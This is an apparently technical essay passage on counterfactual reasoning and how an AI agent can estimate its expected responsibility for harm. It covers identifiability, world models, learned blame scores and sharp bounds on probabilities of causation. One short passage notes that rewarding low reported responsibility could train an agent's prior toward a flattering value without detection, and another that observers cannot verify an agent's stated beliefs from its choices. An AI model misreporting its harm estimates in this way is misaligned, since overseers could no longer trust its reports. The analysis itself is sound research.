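Bareinboim and colleagues draw a corollary from their theorem: "To answer questions at Layer i, one needs knowledge at Layer i or higher." This would be false as a claim about every question, and they warn against treating the theorem as a general impossibility result.

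The handover agent *can* answer this rung-three question: in the cases where it kept the job, how often would a miss have followed if it had handed the job over? Suppose that, following its usual habits, it hands over in 40% of cases, and 45% of those end in a miss. Cases with both a handover and a miss then make up 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.18 of the total. The coin flips show that a handover would lead to a miss (Y_1=1) in 0.3 of all cases. The remaining 0.12 must come from the 60% of cases in which the agent kept the job, so the answer is 0.12/0.6 = 0.2. Shpitser and Pearl (2007), in *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested*, note that this subtraction works for any action with two options, whatever the causal relationships among the variables.

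Many rung-three quantities can be identifiable in a model even when rung three doesn't collapse. This is consistent with the theorem, because collapse concerns all rung-three statements at once, while identifiability concerns a single quantity, given particular data and assumptions.

*Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy*, by Shpitser and Pearl (2008), gives a procedure for telling which ones are. It assumes that the results of all experiments are available, along with a causal graph. The graph has an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects, and marks which variables share background noise. It leaves out the equations. The procedure has four steps:

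1. Draw a copy of the graph for each situation that the question mentions, such as what actually happened and what would have happened under another action. All the copies share the same noise.
2. Merge any copies of a variable that must have the same value. A variable that the action can't affect, for example, needs only one copy.
3. Sort the variables that matter to the question into groups connected by shared noise.
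4. Check each group for a conflict, in which a direct cause of one member has one value for that member but a different value elsewhere in the group.

The procedure produces a formula for the answer in terms of experimental results unless there is a conflict. In that case, the graph and the experiments are not enough to determine the answer, although the subtraction above still works when the action has only two options.

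A simplified version of their worked example shows how a question can pass. A patient took dose x' of a drug, and we want to know how likely a symptom Y would have been at dose x. Frail patients choose lower doses and are also more prone to the symptom, so the dose and the symptom share noise. But the drug affects the symptom only through the level W of some substance in the blood, and W has its own separate noise. The answer is then

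P(Y_x=1 | X=x') = Σ_w P(Y_w=1 | X=x') × P(W_x=w),

where Y_w is the symptom with the blood level set to w, and W_x is the blood level at dose x. One experiment sets the blood level directly and records which dose each patient had chosen. Another sets the dose and records the blood level. Neither has to give the same patient two doses.

p fails the test. It involves two copies of Y with the same noise, and the handover is a direct cause of both, with the value 1 for one copy and 0 for the other. Recording the steps in between doesn't help by itself. If the handover affects misses only by lengthening the second agent's queue, there are two copies of the queue length, and the same conflict arises there.

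This conclusion assumes nothing about the form of the equations. If they are linear, for example, every counterfactual is identifiable. Shpitser and Pearl use this point to answer Dawid, who had argued that researchers should avoid counterfactuals because no one can test them directly. They reply that researchers have to analyze counterfactuals to find out which ones experiments can settle and what further assumptions would settle the rest.

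### Why data cannot confirm a collapse

The theorem allows for exceptions, and Bareinboim and colleagues give one in which X is a fair coin and Y always equals X. Any model that fits the experiments must make Y equal to X in every background condition with positive probability, so every counterfactual has the same probability in all such models. In the handover example, the second agent would miss the command whenever it had the extra job and never otherwise. All the cases would be in one cell of the table and p would be 1, leaving no cases to swap.

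Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, prove that an agent can't find out from data that it is in such a model. Part of their motivation is a standard complaint that measure-zero results depend on the choice of measure. They instead use topology, which describes which sets of probabilities lie close together. In their setting, the collections of experimental results that determine every counterfactual form a "meager" set. This means the set is made up of countably many pieces, each so thin that every region contains a smaller region free of that piece.

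This topological result limits what experiments can verify. A hypothesis is verifiable here if there is a series of tests on ever larger samples for which the chance of accepting the hypothesis stays below a fixed limit at every sample size if it is false, and approaches 1 if it is true. A meager set contains no verifiable hypothesis except the empty one. So no experiment can verify an assumption strong enough to justify counterfactual inference in general, even if the experimenter gets a sample from every conceivable experiment at every step.

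Suppose the handover agent suspects that the second agent never misses a command without the extra job. If so, p would equal the chance of a miss after a handover, because the handover would have caused every such miss. But if the true rate of misses without the job were one in ten million, the handover agent would still have about a 90% chance of seeing no misses in a million cases. No number of caught commands can therefore establish that the rate is exactly zero, although a single miss would refute the hypothesis.

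A million caught commands are still valuable evidence. If the rate without the extra job is at most one in a hundred thousand, p is within one hundred-thousandth of the chance of a miss after a handover. Both versions of the theorem concern only whether the answer is fixed exactly, so a model can fail to collapse even when the possible answers lie in a very narrow range.

### Whether engineered systems are typical

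A natural objection is that AI agents mostly deal with software and machines, whose equations are chosen by engineers rather than drawn at random from a smooth distribution. Engineers often want a component to do exactly the same thing every time, which puts it on one of the edges that the theorem excludes because they have no volume. Ibeling and Icard make a related point about causal assumptions in general, that not all small sets are alike and ruling one out may need a better reason than its size.

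The objection is correct about the theorem alone. We can infer little about a model that someone built on purpose from the fact that almost all models have some property. Bareinboim and colleagues also accept that anyone who knows the mechanisms, as scientists do in Newtonian physics, can derive the counterfactuals directly from them. An agent with the second agent's source code and a good account of its network might be able to calculate p. But it would then be relying on knowledge of the design as well as experiments, as premise 2 implies it must.

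Building a system from predictable parts does not make its rungs collapse either. Every structural causal model, including those of the broken link and the sleeping agent, is deterministic once the background noise has a value. Collapse depends on whether anything outside the model affects the outcome. The second agent may be ordinary software that always responds the same way to the same inputs, but if the first agent's model leaves out the network traffic and the exact timing of the command, these act as noise.

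Some engineered systems are designed in a way that keeps the causal hierarchy from collapsing. The mixed model combines the treatment with a random bit so that changing either one flips the outcome. The one-time pad, a classic encryption method, combines each bit of a message with a random key bit in the same way. It is secure because the encrypted bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the message is. For the same reason, no experiment on the message alone can show whether the message affects the encrypted bit.

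The coin flips leave p undetermined whenever each action sometimes leads to a miss and sometimes doesn't. The agent can confirm this by observing one miss and one caught command under each action, so it doesn't have to decide whether its world is typical. Records of what the agent does when it follows its usual habits could narrow p further. Ibeling and Icard prove that these records still don't determine p if, among the cases in which the agent would have kept the job, neither action makes a miss certain or impossible.

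So the objection is strongest when engineering has made failures very rare under one of the actions, because p is then nearly determined even without a collapse. The handover agent's miss rates of 0.3 and 0.2 are too high for this.

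## What a learned world model can and cannot tell an agent about its own blame

The third premise of the pessimistic argument is that a learned world model holds only rung-one and rung-two data. This is true of the usual training records, which show one action and one result per case. But a model trained on them may not answer even rung-two questions correctly. A model that can simulate outcomes also produces answers to rung-three questions, although nothing in its training checks them.

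### What a predictor learns

Training typically adjusts a world model to give more probability to whatever came next in the records. With enough data, its predictions match the frequencies in those records. For the handover agent, the model learns what share of past handovers ended in a miss. That share might be different if the agent handed over regardless of its usual reasons, depending on what those reasons were.

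Recall the earlier example in which the agent, following its habits, hands over in 40% of cases and 45% of those end in a miss. This could happen if its queue tends to be long when the network is busy:

| First agent's queue | Share of cases | Chance that it hands over | Chance of a miss after a handover |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Short | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

A world model that doesn't take the queue length as an input will predict a miss after 45% of handovers, because most of the handovers in its records happened when the queue was long. This is a rung-one quantity. The coin-flip experiment gives 30%, and more records of the same kind only bring the model's prediction closer to 45%.

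If the queue length is an input, the model predicts 0.5 for a long queue and 0.1 for a short one. These predictions are on rung two as long as nothing else connects the agent's choices to the misses. Averaging them over all cases gives 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.3, as in the experiment.

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, state that for driving models, predicting from a recorded action is the same as predicting from an intervention only if the action carries no information about the world beyond what the model already has. An agent that chooses by coin flip meets this condition, but a driver who brakes for something outside the camera's view does not.

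A model can also be on rung two for some interventions but not others. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical AI that knows exactly how each of two treatments affects patients' blood pressure and health. Doctors then want to use it for patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Two models fit everything the AI has learned. In one, the first treatment works for 80% of these patients and the second for 20%. In the other, the figures are 40% and 80%, so the AI should choose the second treatment instead.

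### The same predictions with different couplings

Suppose that the handover agent's world model has learned the two miss rates, 0.3 and 0.2, exactly. To simulate a case, the program draws a random number U between 0 and 1 and converts it into a miss or a catch. It can do this in many ways, including these three, where V is a second random number independent of U:

| Simulator | Miss with handover if | Miss without handover if | p |
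| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aligned | U < 0.3 | U < 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Independent | U < 0.3 | V < 0.2 | 0.24 |
| Opposed | U < 0.3 | U ≥ 0.8 | 0.3 |

All three produce misses at the right rate for each action, so they fit the training records equally well. They could share a neural network and its weights and differ only in the last line of code, which converts the random number into an outcome.

An engineer can't reliably estimate p by running the model twice from the same state with the same random seed, once with the handover and once without. The aligned simulator would give 0.1 and the opposed one 0.3, and the difference comes from a programming choice that has nothing to do with the second agent. Using a new random number for each run also requires an assumption, that the two potential outcomes are independent.

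*World Models* (Zidan, Pan et al., 2026), a survey of the field, suggests at one point that an agent can compare futures "under identical environmental conditions" by fixing the model's starting state and changing only the actions. That is true only if the starting state includes everything that will matter later, or if the two runs share noise as they would in the real world. Otherwise, if the network link might fail after the start, it could fail in one run and not in the other. The survey acknowledges elsewhere that models can fit the observed data perfectly and still imply different counterfactuals.

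*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, attributes such disagreements to different couplings between the factual and hypothetical worlds. It adds that they can remain even among models that agree about interventions, and that scale doesn't automatically supply the assumptions needed to settle them. When no one can verify those assumptions, it recommends that a model output uncertainty or bounds rather than one confident imagined future.

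Recording more cases doesn't help choose between the three simulators, but recording more about each case might. Suppose the broken-link story is true, the handover doesn't affect the link, and the records include whether the link was down. The coin flips would then show that the second agent always misses the command when the link is down. When the link is up, it misses one command in eight after a handover and none without one. So the handover makes the difference only when the link is up, and then in one case out of eight. The link is up 80% of the time, so p is 0.8 × 1/8 = 0.1.

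Even if the miss rates in these groups are only close to 0 or 1, p must be close to 0.1. So premise 3 is partly a claim about how much each record contains. A world model that predicts misses from the handover alone can't determine p, but it could estimate p closely if it also used the right extra variable.

### An estimate that data never correct

The formal accounts by Chockler and Halpern, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, and Beckers avoid this problem because they take the agent's epistemic state as given. Every causal model in that state comes with complete equations, so the agent can always calculate an average. This is a reasonable way to define blame, which depends on what the agent believed when it acted, but it leaves open which of those beliefs the agent could have learned.

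The two-model example at the start showed that an agent can give the broken link and the sleeping agent equal weight forever. The same thing happens with a prior that covers every possible value of p. Write a for the chance of a miss with the handover and b for the chance without it. Suppose the agent sees m₁ misses in n₁ handovers and m₀ misses in the n₀ cases in which it kept the job. The probability of any particular sequence of such results is

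a^m₁ (1 − a)^(n₁ − m₁) × b^m₀ (1 − b)^(n₀ − m₀).

This is the likelihood, and it doesn't contain p. By Bayes' rule,

posterior(a, b, p) ∝ likelihood(a, b) × prior(a, b) × prior(p | a, b).

The results can shift probability from one pair of miss rates to another, but for any given pair, they multiply the probability of every value of p by the same factor. As the trials accumulate, the agent becomes certain that a = 0.3 and b = 0.2, and its distribution over p becomes its prior distribution over p given those two rates.

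An agent that knew both rates from the start would therefore learn nothing about p, but one that had to find them out would learn something at first. For example, if it began by treating every possible four-cell table as equally likely, its expected responsibility would start at 0.25, the average size of a cell. Learning the miss rates would rule out values of p below 0.1 and above 0.3 and leave the rest equally likely. Its estimate would then settle at 0.2, and more trials would not change it.

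Other priors settle on other numbers:

| Prior for p, given miss rates of 0.3 and 0.2 | Expected responsibility after unlimited data |
| --- | --- |
| Density falls steadily from a peak at 0.1 to zero at 0.3 | 0.167 |
| All values from 0.1 to 0.3 equally likely | 0.2 |
| Density rises steadily from zero at 0.1 to a peak at 0.3 | 0.233 |
| Certain that the potential outcomes are independent | 0.24 |

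Suppose a designer forbids any action with expected responsibility above 0.22. Agents with the first two priors will hand over the job, and agents with the last two will keep it. They all have the same data and make the same predictions, so further handovers will never show that any of them is wrong.

This is hard to notice from outside because the estimate settles as data come in, just as a well-measured quantity would. It also means that if developers rewarded an agent for reporting low expected responsibility, training could push its prior towards 0.1 without making any of its predictions worse.

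### Learning blame from data on rung two

Hammond and Belle (2018), in *Deep Tractable Probabilistic Models for Moral Responsibility*, built a system that learns from data how to assign blame. They used Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's existing definition, which combines δ with a cost term.

Hammond and Belle replace the epistemic state with a distribution over the recorded variables, which are the context, the decisions and the outcomes. The probability of each combination of values is the sum over all sets of equations that would produce it. This discards the information that distinguishes the broken link from the sleeping agent, but calculating δ doesn't require it.

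Their system stores the distribution as a probabilistic sentential decision diagram, a kind of circuit that can calculate probabilities quickly and rule out impossible combinations, such as the same person being on both tracks in a trolley problem. To get from rung one to rung two, they assume that the recorded context includes the direct causes of the agent's action. They can then average over contexts, as the handover agent could average over long and short queues.

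The cost term could have reintroduced rung-three counterfactuals. Hammond and Belle avoid this by counting every recorded outcome that affects utility as part of the cost. No outcome is then held at the value it had under a different action, so the difference in cost is just a difference in expected utility, which is on rung two.

They tested the system on three datasets:

| Dataset | Records | Variables |
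| --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated decisions about lung cancer tests and treatment | 100,000 | 12 |
| Choices of over 1,000 players in a game about assigning work to a team | 7,446 | 21 |
| Survey about trolley problems | 360 | 23 |

In the lung cancer data, an invasive test called a mediastinoscopy carries a risk of death. The system correctly gave a blame score of 0 to not doing the test when the patient died during diagnosis. In the team game, failing to spread tasks evenly got a blame score of 0.002 for missing the top timeliness rating, and avoiding random assignment got 0.

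In each of the trolley survey's 30 situations, the system's most likely choice was the one that most respondents had made. Hammond and Belle then asked how much blame someone would deserve for the death of their family after diverting a trolley onto a side track without being sure who was there. The score roughly doubled, as they had expected, from 0.264 when the family had a 0.3 chance of being on that track to 0.554 when the chance was 0.6.

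Both scores look too high, however. The survey described a switch that worked only 60% of the time, so δ should be at most 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 in the first case and 0.36 in the second. The system had only 360 records for 30 situations, so its data probably included very few people who diverted a trolley towards their family. More survey responses would reduce this estimation error, but not an error in the prior for p.

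These tests show that the system can learn a distribution and calculate sensible blame scores from it. They don't show that people would agree with the scores, because Hammond and Belle checked only whether blame was zero, higher or lower where they expected. For the handover agent, the δ given by the same method would approach 0.1 as data accumulated.

### What a capable agent must have learned

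*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent needs a causal model to perform well in many different environments, but the model in the proof is on rung two.

They consider an agent that sees part of its environment and makes a decision whose payoff also depends on that environment. They then change the environment with local interventions, which set a variable to a fixed value or otherwise transform its value, and with random mixtures of these. If the agent always chooses optimally after such changes, anyone who knows its choices can almost always reconstruct the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that affect its payoff. If the agent is only nearly optimal, the reconstruction is approximate, and for small losses its error grows in proportion to the loss.

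The reconstruction relies on finding the point at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose that an onlooker bets on whether the second agent will miss the stop command and wins 1 unit for a correct guess. No one hands over a job, so the chance of a miss is 0.2 and the onlooker bets on a catch. Now suppose that, with probability λ, someone blocks the command and guarantees a miss. The onlooker should switch to betting on a miss once

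λ + (1 − λ) × 0.2 > 0.5,

which happens when λ passes 0.375. An observer who sees the onlooker switch at 0.375 can work backwards to the miss rate of 0.2. If the first agent always hands over, the switch comes at about 0.286, which reveals the miss rate of 0.3.

We can't infer anything about p from the bets, because the onlooker should switch at the same two points in the broken-link world and the sleeping-agent world. Richens and Everitt's procedure recovers a causal Bayesian network, which is a graph plus the probability of each variable given its direct causes. This network is enough to answer every rung-two question about those variables, but it doesn't determine the coupling because it doesn't include the equations or the background noise.

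The result therefore supports one part of the third premise and weakens another. It gives a reason to expect very adaptable agents to get beyond rung one. But an agent that cares only about actual outcomes can perform perfectly without knowing p, so competition for better performance gives it no reason to learn p.

Richens and Everitt hope that causal models extracted from capable agents could support formal definitions of harm and intention. To support a definition of counterfactual harm, such a model would have to include a coupling that their extraction procedure does not recover. Their proof also requires the agent to handle a very wide range of changes, and it covers only decisions that don't affect the environment. The onlooker's bet is such a decision and the handover isn't, though they expect the result to extend to decisions like the handover.

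### World models as simulators of what might have been

A structural causal model answers a counterfactual question about a past case in three steps:

1. *Abduction*: use what happened to work out which background conditions are likely.
2. *Action*: replace the action that the agent took with the alternative.
3. *Prediction*: calculate what would have followed under the same background conditions.

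*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* gives the example of a robot that grasps an object from a different direction. The object may move differently, but its weight and friction must stay the same in both simulations. Otherwise, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the grasp.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether driving models meet this standard. Developers of several such models have said the models can predict counterfactuals, usually based on videos generated for alternative manoeuvres. In one of the study's examples, a car approaches a junction and a red car then emerges from a side street. The question is what the camera would have recorded if the first car had accelerated. The usual method gives the model the new trajectory and the video up to the junction, but not the later footage in which the red car appears. The model can therefore produce a realistic video with no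 red car in it.

Recordings of real traffic can't show what would have happened under a different action, so Zhang and colleagues used the driving simulator CARLA, which can rerun the same scene with the action changed. They tested two models of different types, and the usual method failed to match the reruns for both. They then tried a simple correction that required no further training. It calculates where the objects visible in the original video would appear from the new camera position and lets the world model fill in the rest. This recovered much of what the models had missed.

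The correction works because the study assumes that the other vehicles would have moved the same way whatever the first car did. This is plausible for the second or so that the study covers, before other drivers can react. The assumption supplies the coupling between the actual and alternative outcomes, because once the red car appears in the video, its position under the alternative action is known too.

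The handover agent has no such assumption, so abduction gives it different answers in different models. Suppose it reviews 100 handovers, and 30 ended in a miss. In the broken-link model, a miss after a handover means that condition 1, 2 or 3 held, and in two of the three the second agent would have missed the command anyway, so the agent would attribute about 10 of the 30 misses to its own choices. In the sleeping-agent model, it would attribute all 30 to its own choices. Reviewing more handovers would not change either proportion.

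Before it acts, the agent only has to average over what might happen. It can't make the driving models' mistake of ignoring what happened next, because nothing has happened yet. But the average still depends on the coupling, so supplying the missing evidence would not be enough here, although it was enough for the driving models.

### What an observer can learn about the agent's beliefs

Bellot and colleagues prove that a designer who watches what an agent does can, in general, find only a range for how much harm the agent thinks it is causing. They assume that the agent acts on some internal causal model and that this model is *grounded*, meaning it correctly predicts the results of each available decision. The designer sees the decisions and their results but can't look inside the model.

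Bellot and colleagues define harm as Richens and colleagues do, so the harm the agent expects from handing over the job, compared with keeping it, is its own estimate of p. The observer knows the second agent catches the command 70% of the time with the handover and 80% without it. The agent's estimate must therefore be at least 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1. It can't be more than 0.3, because only 30% of handovers end in a miss.

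The formula printed in their theorem would give a range of 0.5 to 0.7 here, but that is the range for the chance that the second agent catches the command either way, so the printed formula appears to be a mistake. The proof correctly reduces harm to the chance that the outcome would be good under the default and bad under the agent's decision, which gives 0.1 to 0.3.

The range is wider if the agent is only approximately grounded. If the observer knows only that the agent's beliefs about the two miss rates are within 0.05 of the truth, the agent's estimate of p could be anything from 0 to 0.35. An observer can still learn more from behaviour about harm here than about one common definition of fairness, which asks whether a person would have fared equally well as a member of another group. Bellot and colleagues show that the range for that definition always has a width of 1 when utility runs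 from 0 to 1, so an observer can never conclude from behaviour alone that an agent believes its decisions are close to fair.

The observer's range for the agent's belief is the same as the agent's range for the true value of p, because both have only the two miss rates as evidence. If the agent reports an expected responsibility of 0.12, the observer can't tell from the agent's ordinary choices whether it believes this.

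An agent that obeys a limit on its expected responsibility would reveal more. The designer could gradually lower the limit and note when the agent stopped handing over jobs. If it stopped when the limit fell below 0.2, its estimate would be 0.2, provided it was following the limit faithfully. The designer would then know what the agent believed about p, but would need other information to know whether that belief was correct.

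## Bounds on responsibility when the counterfactuals are unknown

The coin flips do not determine p, but they restrict it to between 0.1 and 0.3. The inner cells of the handover table are p, 0.3 − p, p − 0.1 and 0.8 − p, and none of them can be negative. The broken link gives p = 0.1, the sleeping agent gives p = 0.3, and mixtures of the two give every value in between. These bounds are called sharp because no further analysis of the same data could narrow them.

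### The range for one decision

For any action and any bad outcome, write p1 for the chance of the outcome with the action and p0 for the chance without it. The same argument then gives

max(0, p1 − p0) ≤ PNS ≤ min(p1, 1 − p0),

where PNS is the probability of necessity and sufficiency, which is p in the handover example. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, derived this range, along with narrower ones that use more data.

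So the agent can learn bounds on its expected responsibility even though it can't learn the exact value, and the bounds are sometimes enough to decide whether an action is allowed. If a designer forbids any action with an expected responsibility above 0.35, the agent is allowed to hand over the job whichever story is true. If the limit is 0.05, handing over the job is forbidden in either case. Only a limit between 0.1 and 0.3 leaves the question open, and a later section discusses what to do then.

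The lower end of the range is Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's δ, their degree of blameworthiness before accounting for costs. An agent that uses δ as its estimate of p therefore assumes the most favourable coupling the data allow.

A related quantity, the probability of necessity (PN), is the chance that a miss would not have occurred without the handover, given that both occurred. For handovers that the agent chose by coin flip, PN is p divided by the chance of a miss after a handover, so it lies between 0.1/0.3 = 1/3 and 1. In general, its lower bound is 1 − p0/p1, which is at least one half when the action at least doubles the risk. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often required a doubled risk before holding a defendant responsible. They call this a conservative reading of "more probable than not", because PN can be well above one half even when the risk has not doubled.

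The width of the range for PNS is the smallest of p1, p0, 1 − p1 and 1 − p0. For example, if p1 is at least p0, subtracting the lower bound from the upper bound leaves the smaller of p0 and 1 − p1.

| Chance with action | Chance without | Range for PNS | Width | Range for PN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.33 to 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.85 to 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.89 to 0.95 |
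| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 to 1 |
| 0.001 | 0.0009 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 0.0009 | 0.1 to 1 |

The last row is typical of rare disasters. The upper end of the range is ten times the lower end, even though the range is less than a thousandth wide. If the disaster would kill 10,000 people, the agent's expected responsibility is between one and ten deaths.

### What the agent's habits reveal

The agent may also have records of what happened when it followed its own habits instead of flipping a coin. Tian and Pearl combine the two kinds of data with a linear program. There are eight types of case, one for each combination of Y_1, Y_0 and the agent's habitual choice. The experiments and records fix certain sums of the eight probabilities, and a computer finds the smallest and largest PNS that these sums allow.

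Suppose the first agent, left to itself, hands over half the time. The second agent misses the command in 60% of the cases where the first hands over and in 40% of the cases where it doesn't. The coin-flip results are still 0.3 and 0.2.

| Limit on p | Reason | Value here |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **At least** p1 − p0 | This is the average effect of handing over | 0.1 |
| **At least** P(miss) − p0 | Habit produces more misses than always keeping the job, and only harmful handovers can explain the excess | 0.3 |
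| **At least** p1 − P(miss) | If always handing over produced more misses than habit, extra handovers would have to cause them | −0.2 |
| **At most** p1 | Every case that counts towards p has a miss after a handover | 0.3 |
| **At most** 1 − p0 | Every such case has a catch without one | 0.8 |
| **At most** P(handover, miss) + P(kept, catch) | Such a case must appear in the records in one of these two ways | 0.6 |
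| **At most** p1 − p0 + P(handover, catch) + P(kept, miss) | p exceeds the average effect by the chance that handing over prevents a miss, and those cases must appear in one of these two ways | 0.5 |

P(miss), the overall miss rate under the agent's habits, is 0.5. The highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit are both 0.3, so p is exactly 0.3. PN is exactly 1 for the agent's habitual handovers.

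We can reach the same answer by sorting cases by what the agent is inclined to do. Habitual handovers that end in a miss make up 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 of all cases. The experiment shows that a handover would lead to a miss in 0.3 of all cases, so it would never lead to a miss when the agent is inclined to keep the job. Similarly, misses after the agent keeps the job by habit make up 0.2 of all cases, which accounts for every case in which keeping it would lead to a miss.

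| Agent's inclination | Share of cases | Miss if it hands over | Miss if it keeps the job | Handover makes the difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hand over | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Keep | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| **All cases** | **1** | **0.3** | **0.2** | **0.3** |

No case leads to a miss either way, which rules out the broken link. The sleeping agent fits if both agents tend to be busy at the same times, because the first agent then hands over jobs when the second is too busy to take them and keeps them when the second is about to fall asleep.

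The breakdown also shows that 0.3 is an average over the agent's possible inclinations. The agent's expected responsibility for handing over is 0.6 when it is inclined to hand over and 0 when it is inclined to keep the job. An agent that knows its own inclination should use the figure for that case instead of the average.

Most records are less informative. For example, if the miss rates under the agent's habits were 50% and 30%, p would lie between 0.2 and 0.3, and PN for habitual handovers would lie between 0.8 and 1.

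Tian and Pearl's example is a lawsuit over a man who died after taking a drug. In an invented trial, 16 of 1,000 patients died with the drug and 14 of 1,000 without it. On these figures alone, PN could be as low as 0.125. But in records of patients who chose for themselves, 2 of 1,000 users died, as did 28 of 1,000 non-users. The trial implies that 1.4% of all patients would die without the drug, and the non-users who died already make up 1.4% of everyone in the records. So none of the people who chose the drug would have died without it, and PN for the man is 1.

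In both examples, the extra information comes from confounding, which usually makes causal questions harder. *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation* (Shu and Li, 2026) points out that records add nothing if the choice of action is unrelated to how a case would respond. An agent that always chose by coin flip would therefore gain nothing from its records.

Both examples are also at the limit of what is possible. If 62% of habitual handovers had ended in a miss, those misses would make up 0.31 of all cases, but in the experiment the share of cases in which a handover leads to a miss is only 0.3. Such a contradiction would mean that the estimates were inaccurate or that conditions had changed between the experiment and the records.

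### Covariates and mediators

The agent's inclination is an example of a covariate, a feature of the case that the action doesn't affect. Other covariates work in the same way. The agent calculates a range for each group of cases and then averages the lower ends and the upper ends. Suppose that the second agent is busy in half of all cases:

| Second agent | Miss with handover | Miss without handover | Range for p |
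| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Busy | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 to 0.5 |
| Idle | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 to 0.1 |
| **All cases** | **0.3** | **0.2** | **0.2 to 0.3** |

The overall range is half as wide as before. If the agent can check how busy the second agent is before acting, it can also use the range for that group.

Not every covariate tightens the bounds. If the miss rates were 0.4 and 0.3 in the morning and 0.2 and 0.1 in the afternoon, the averaged bounds would again be 0.1 and 0.3. The lower bound rises only if the action makes the outcome more likely in some groups and less likely in others. The upper bound falls only if p1 + p0 is above 1 in some groups and below 1 in others.

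This second condition is hard to meet for rare disasters. To bring the upper bound below p1, the agent would have to find situations where the disaster is more likely than not under at least one action. Otherwise, it can't rule out that its action would be responsible for every disaster that followed.

*Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (2025) proves that the averaged bounds on PN are sharp. The agent may have measured two covariates in separate datasets but never together. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (Xie and Li, 2026) shows how to combine such datasets in a single optimisation problem, which uses whatever sums each dataset fixes and doesn't require a complete causal graph.

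A covariate can greatly narrow the bounds. In *General Probabilities of Causation with Causal Knowledge*, Shu, Lei and Li (2026) invent a study of 900 people and a drug to prevent diabetes. They ask what share of people would stay healthy if they took the drug regularly, develop prediabetes if they took it occasionally, and develop diabetes if they never took it. Each of these three responses has a probability above one half, and the share of people with all three could be anything from 0 to 0.551. Dividing people by family history of diabetes shrinks the range to between 0 and 0.033, because in each of the three family-history groups one of the responses occurs in only one person in 30.

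A mediator is a step between the action and the outcome. Suppose a handover affects misses only by changing the length of the second agent's queue, and the noise affecting the queue is independent of the noise affecting the misses. The queue is long in 40% of cases with a handover and 20% of cases without one. The second agent misses the command with probability 0.6 when its queue is long and 0.1 when it is short, which gives the usual miss rates of 0.3 with a handover and 0.2 without one.

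A handover can cause a miss in two ways:

- It makes the queue long when it would have been short, in at most 0.4 of cases, and the long queue causes a miss that a short one would have avoided, with probability at most 0.6. This contributes at most 0.24.
- It makes the queue short when it would have been long, in at most 0.2 of cases, and the short queue causes a miss that a long one would have avoided, with probability at most 0.1. This contributes at most 0.02.

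So the upper bound on p falls from 0.3 to 0.26, and the lower bound stays at 0.1. Shu and colleagues likewise improve only the upper bound when they use mediators.

Observing the steps between an action and an outcome can help to explain why the outcome happened in a particular case. But *Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators* (2019) shows that the gain can be modest, even if an investigator could confirm an unlimited number of steps. For one class of processes, an unlimited number was not much better than two. Covariates could narrow the bounds substantially.

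### More than two actions or outcomes

Suppose the agent can also hand over half of the job, which leads to a miss in 25% of cases. "Had it acted otherwise" now has two possible meanings. If handing over the whole job counts as making the difference when *some* alternative would have avoided the miss, the agent's expected responsibility is between 0.1 and 0.3. If it counts only when *every* alternative would have avoided the miss, the range is 0 to 0.3, because each miss might also have occurred under one of the other two options.

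*Identification of Probabilities of Causation* (2025) gives formulas for such ranges with any number of actions and outcomes, and Shu and Li prove that closed-form bounds of this kind are sharp. Take k actions and choose one outcome for each. The target is the probability that, in the same case, each action would lead to its chosen outcome. For action j, write α_j for the chance of its chosen outcome in an experiment, c_j for the share of records with that action, and β_j for the share with both the action and the outcome. The target is at least the largest of

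- 0,
- Σ α_j − (k − 1),
- β_i + Σ_{j≠i} (α_j + c_j − β_j) − (k − 1), for any one of the k actions i,

and at most the smallest of

- Σ β_j plus the share of records with any action outside the k,
- the smallest α_j,
- Σ_{j∈I} (α_j − β_j) / (|I| − 1), for any set I of two or more of the k actions.

With two actions and two outcomes, these are Tian and Pearl's limits. In the handover example, the chosen outcomes are a miss after handing over and a catch after keeping the job. The α's are then 0.3 and 0.8, both β's are 0.3 and both c's are 0.5, so the formulas again give exactly 0.3.

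Before these formulas, researchers could find sharp bounds only by solving a linear program for each problem. With n actions and n outcomes, the standard program has n^n × n unknowns, or 100 billion for n = 10. Shu and Li prove the lower bound by treating the problem as flow through a network. Each event's probability has to go somewhere among the recorded cases, and the events must overlap when there isn't enough room to keep them apart. The most probability that fits without overlap equals the capacity of the network's narrowest bottleneck, and Shu and Li show that only k + 2 possible bottlenecks matter.

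When outcomes are measured on a continuous scale, the bounds on PN can be wide even if the experiment is perfect. Chaoge, Han and colleagues (2026) use two thresholds in *Probabilities of Causation for Continuous Outcomes*. For example, a handover might count as necessary for a long delay only if the second agent takes at least 60 seconds to stop after it and would have taken less than 30 without it. If 20% of handovers lead to the long delay, and 25% of cases without a handover have a delay of at least 30 seconds, PN can be anything from 0 to 1, because anywhere from all to none of the long delays might have occurred in cases that would have taken at least 30 seconds anyway.

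### How many trials the bounds require

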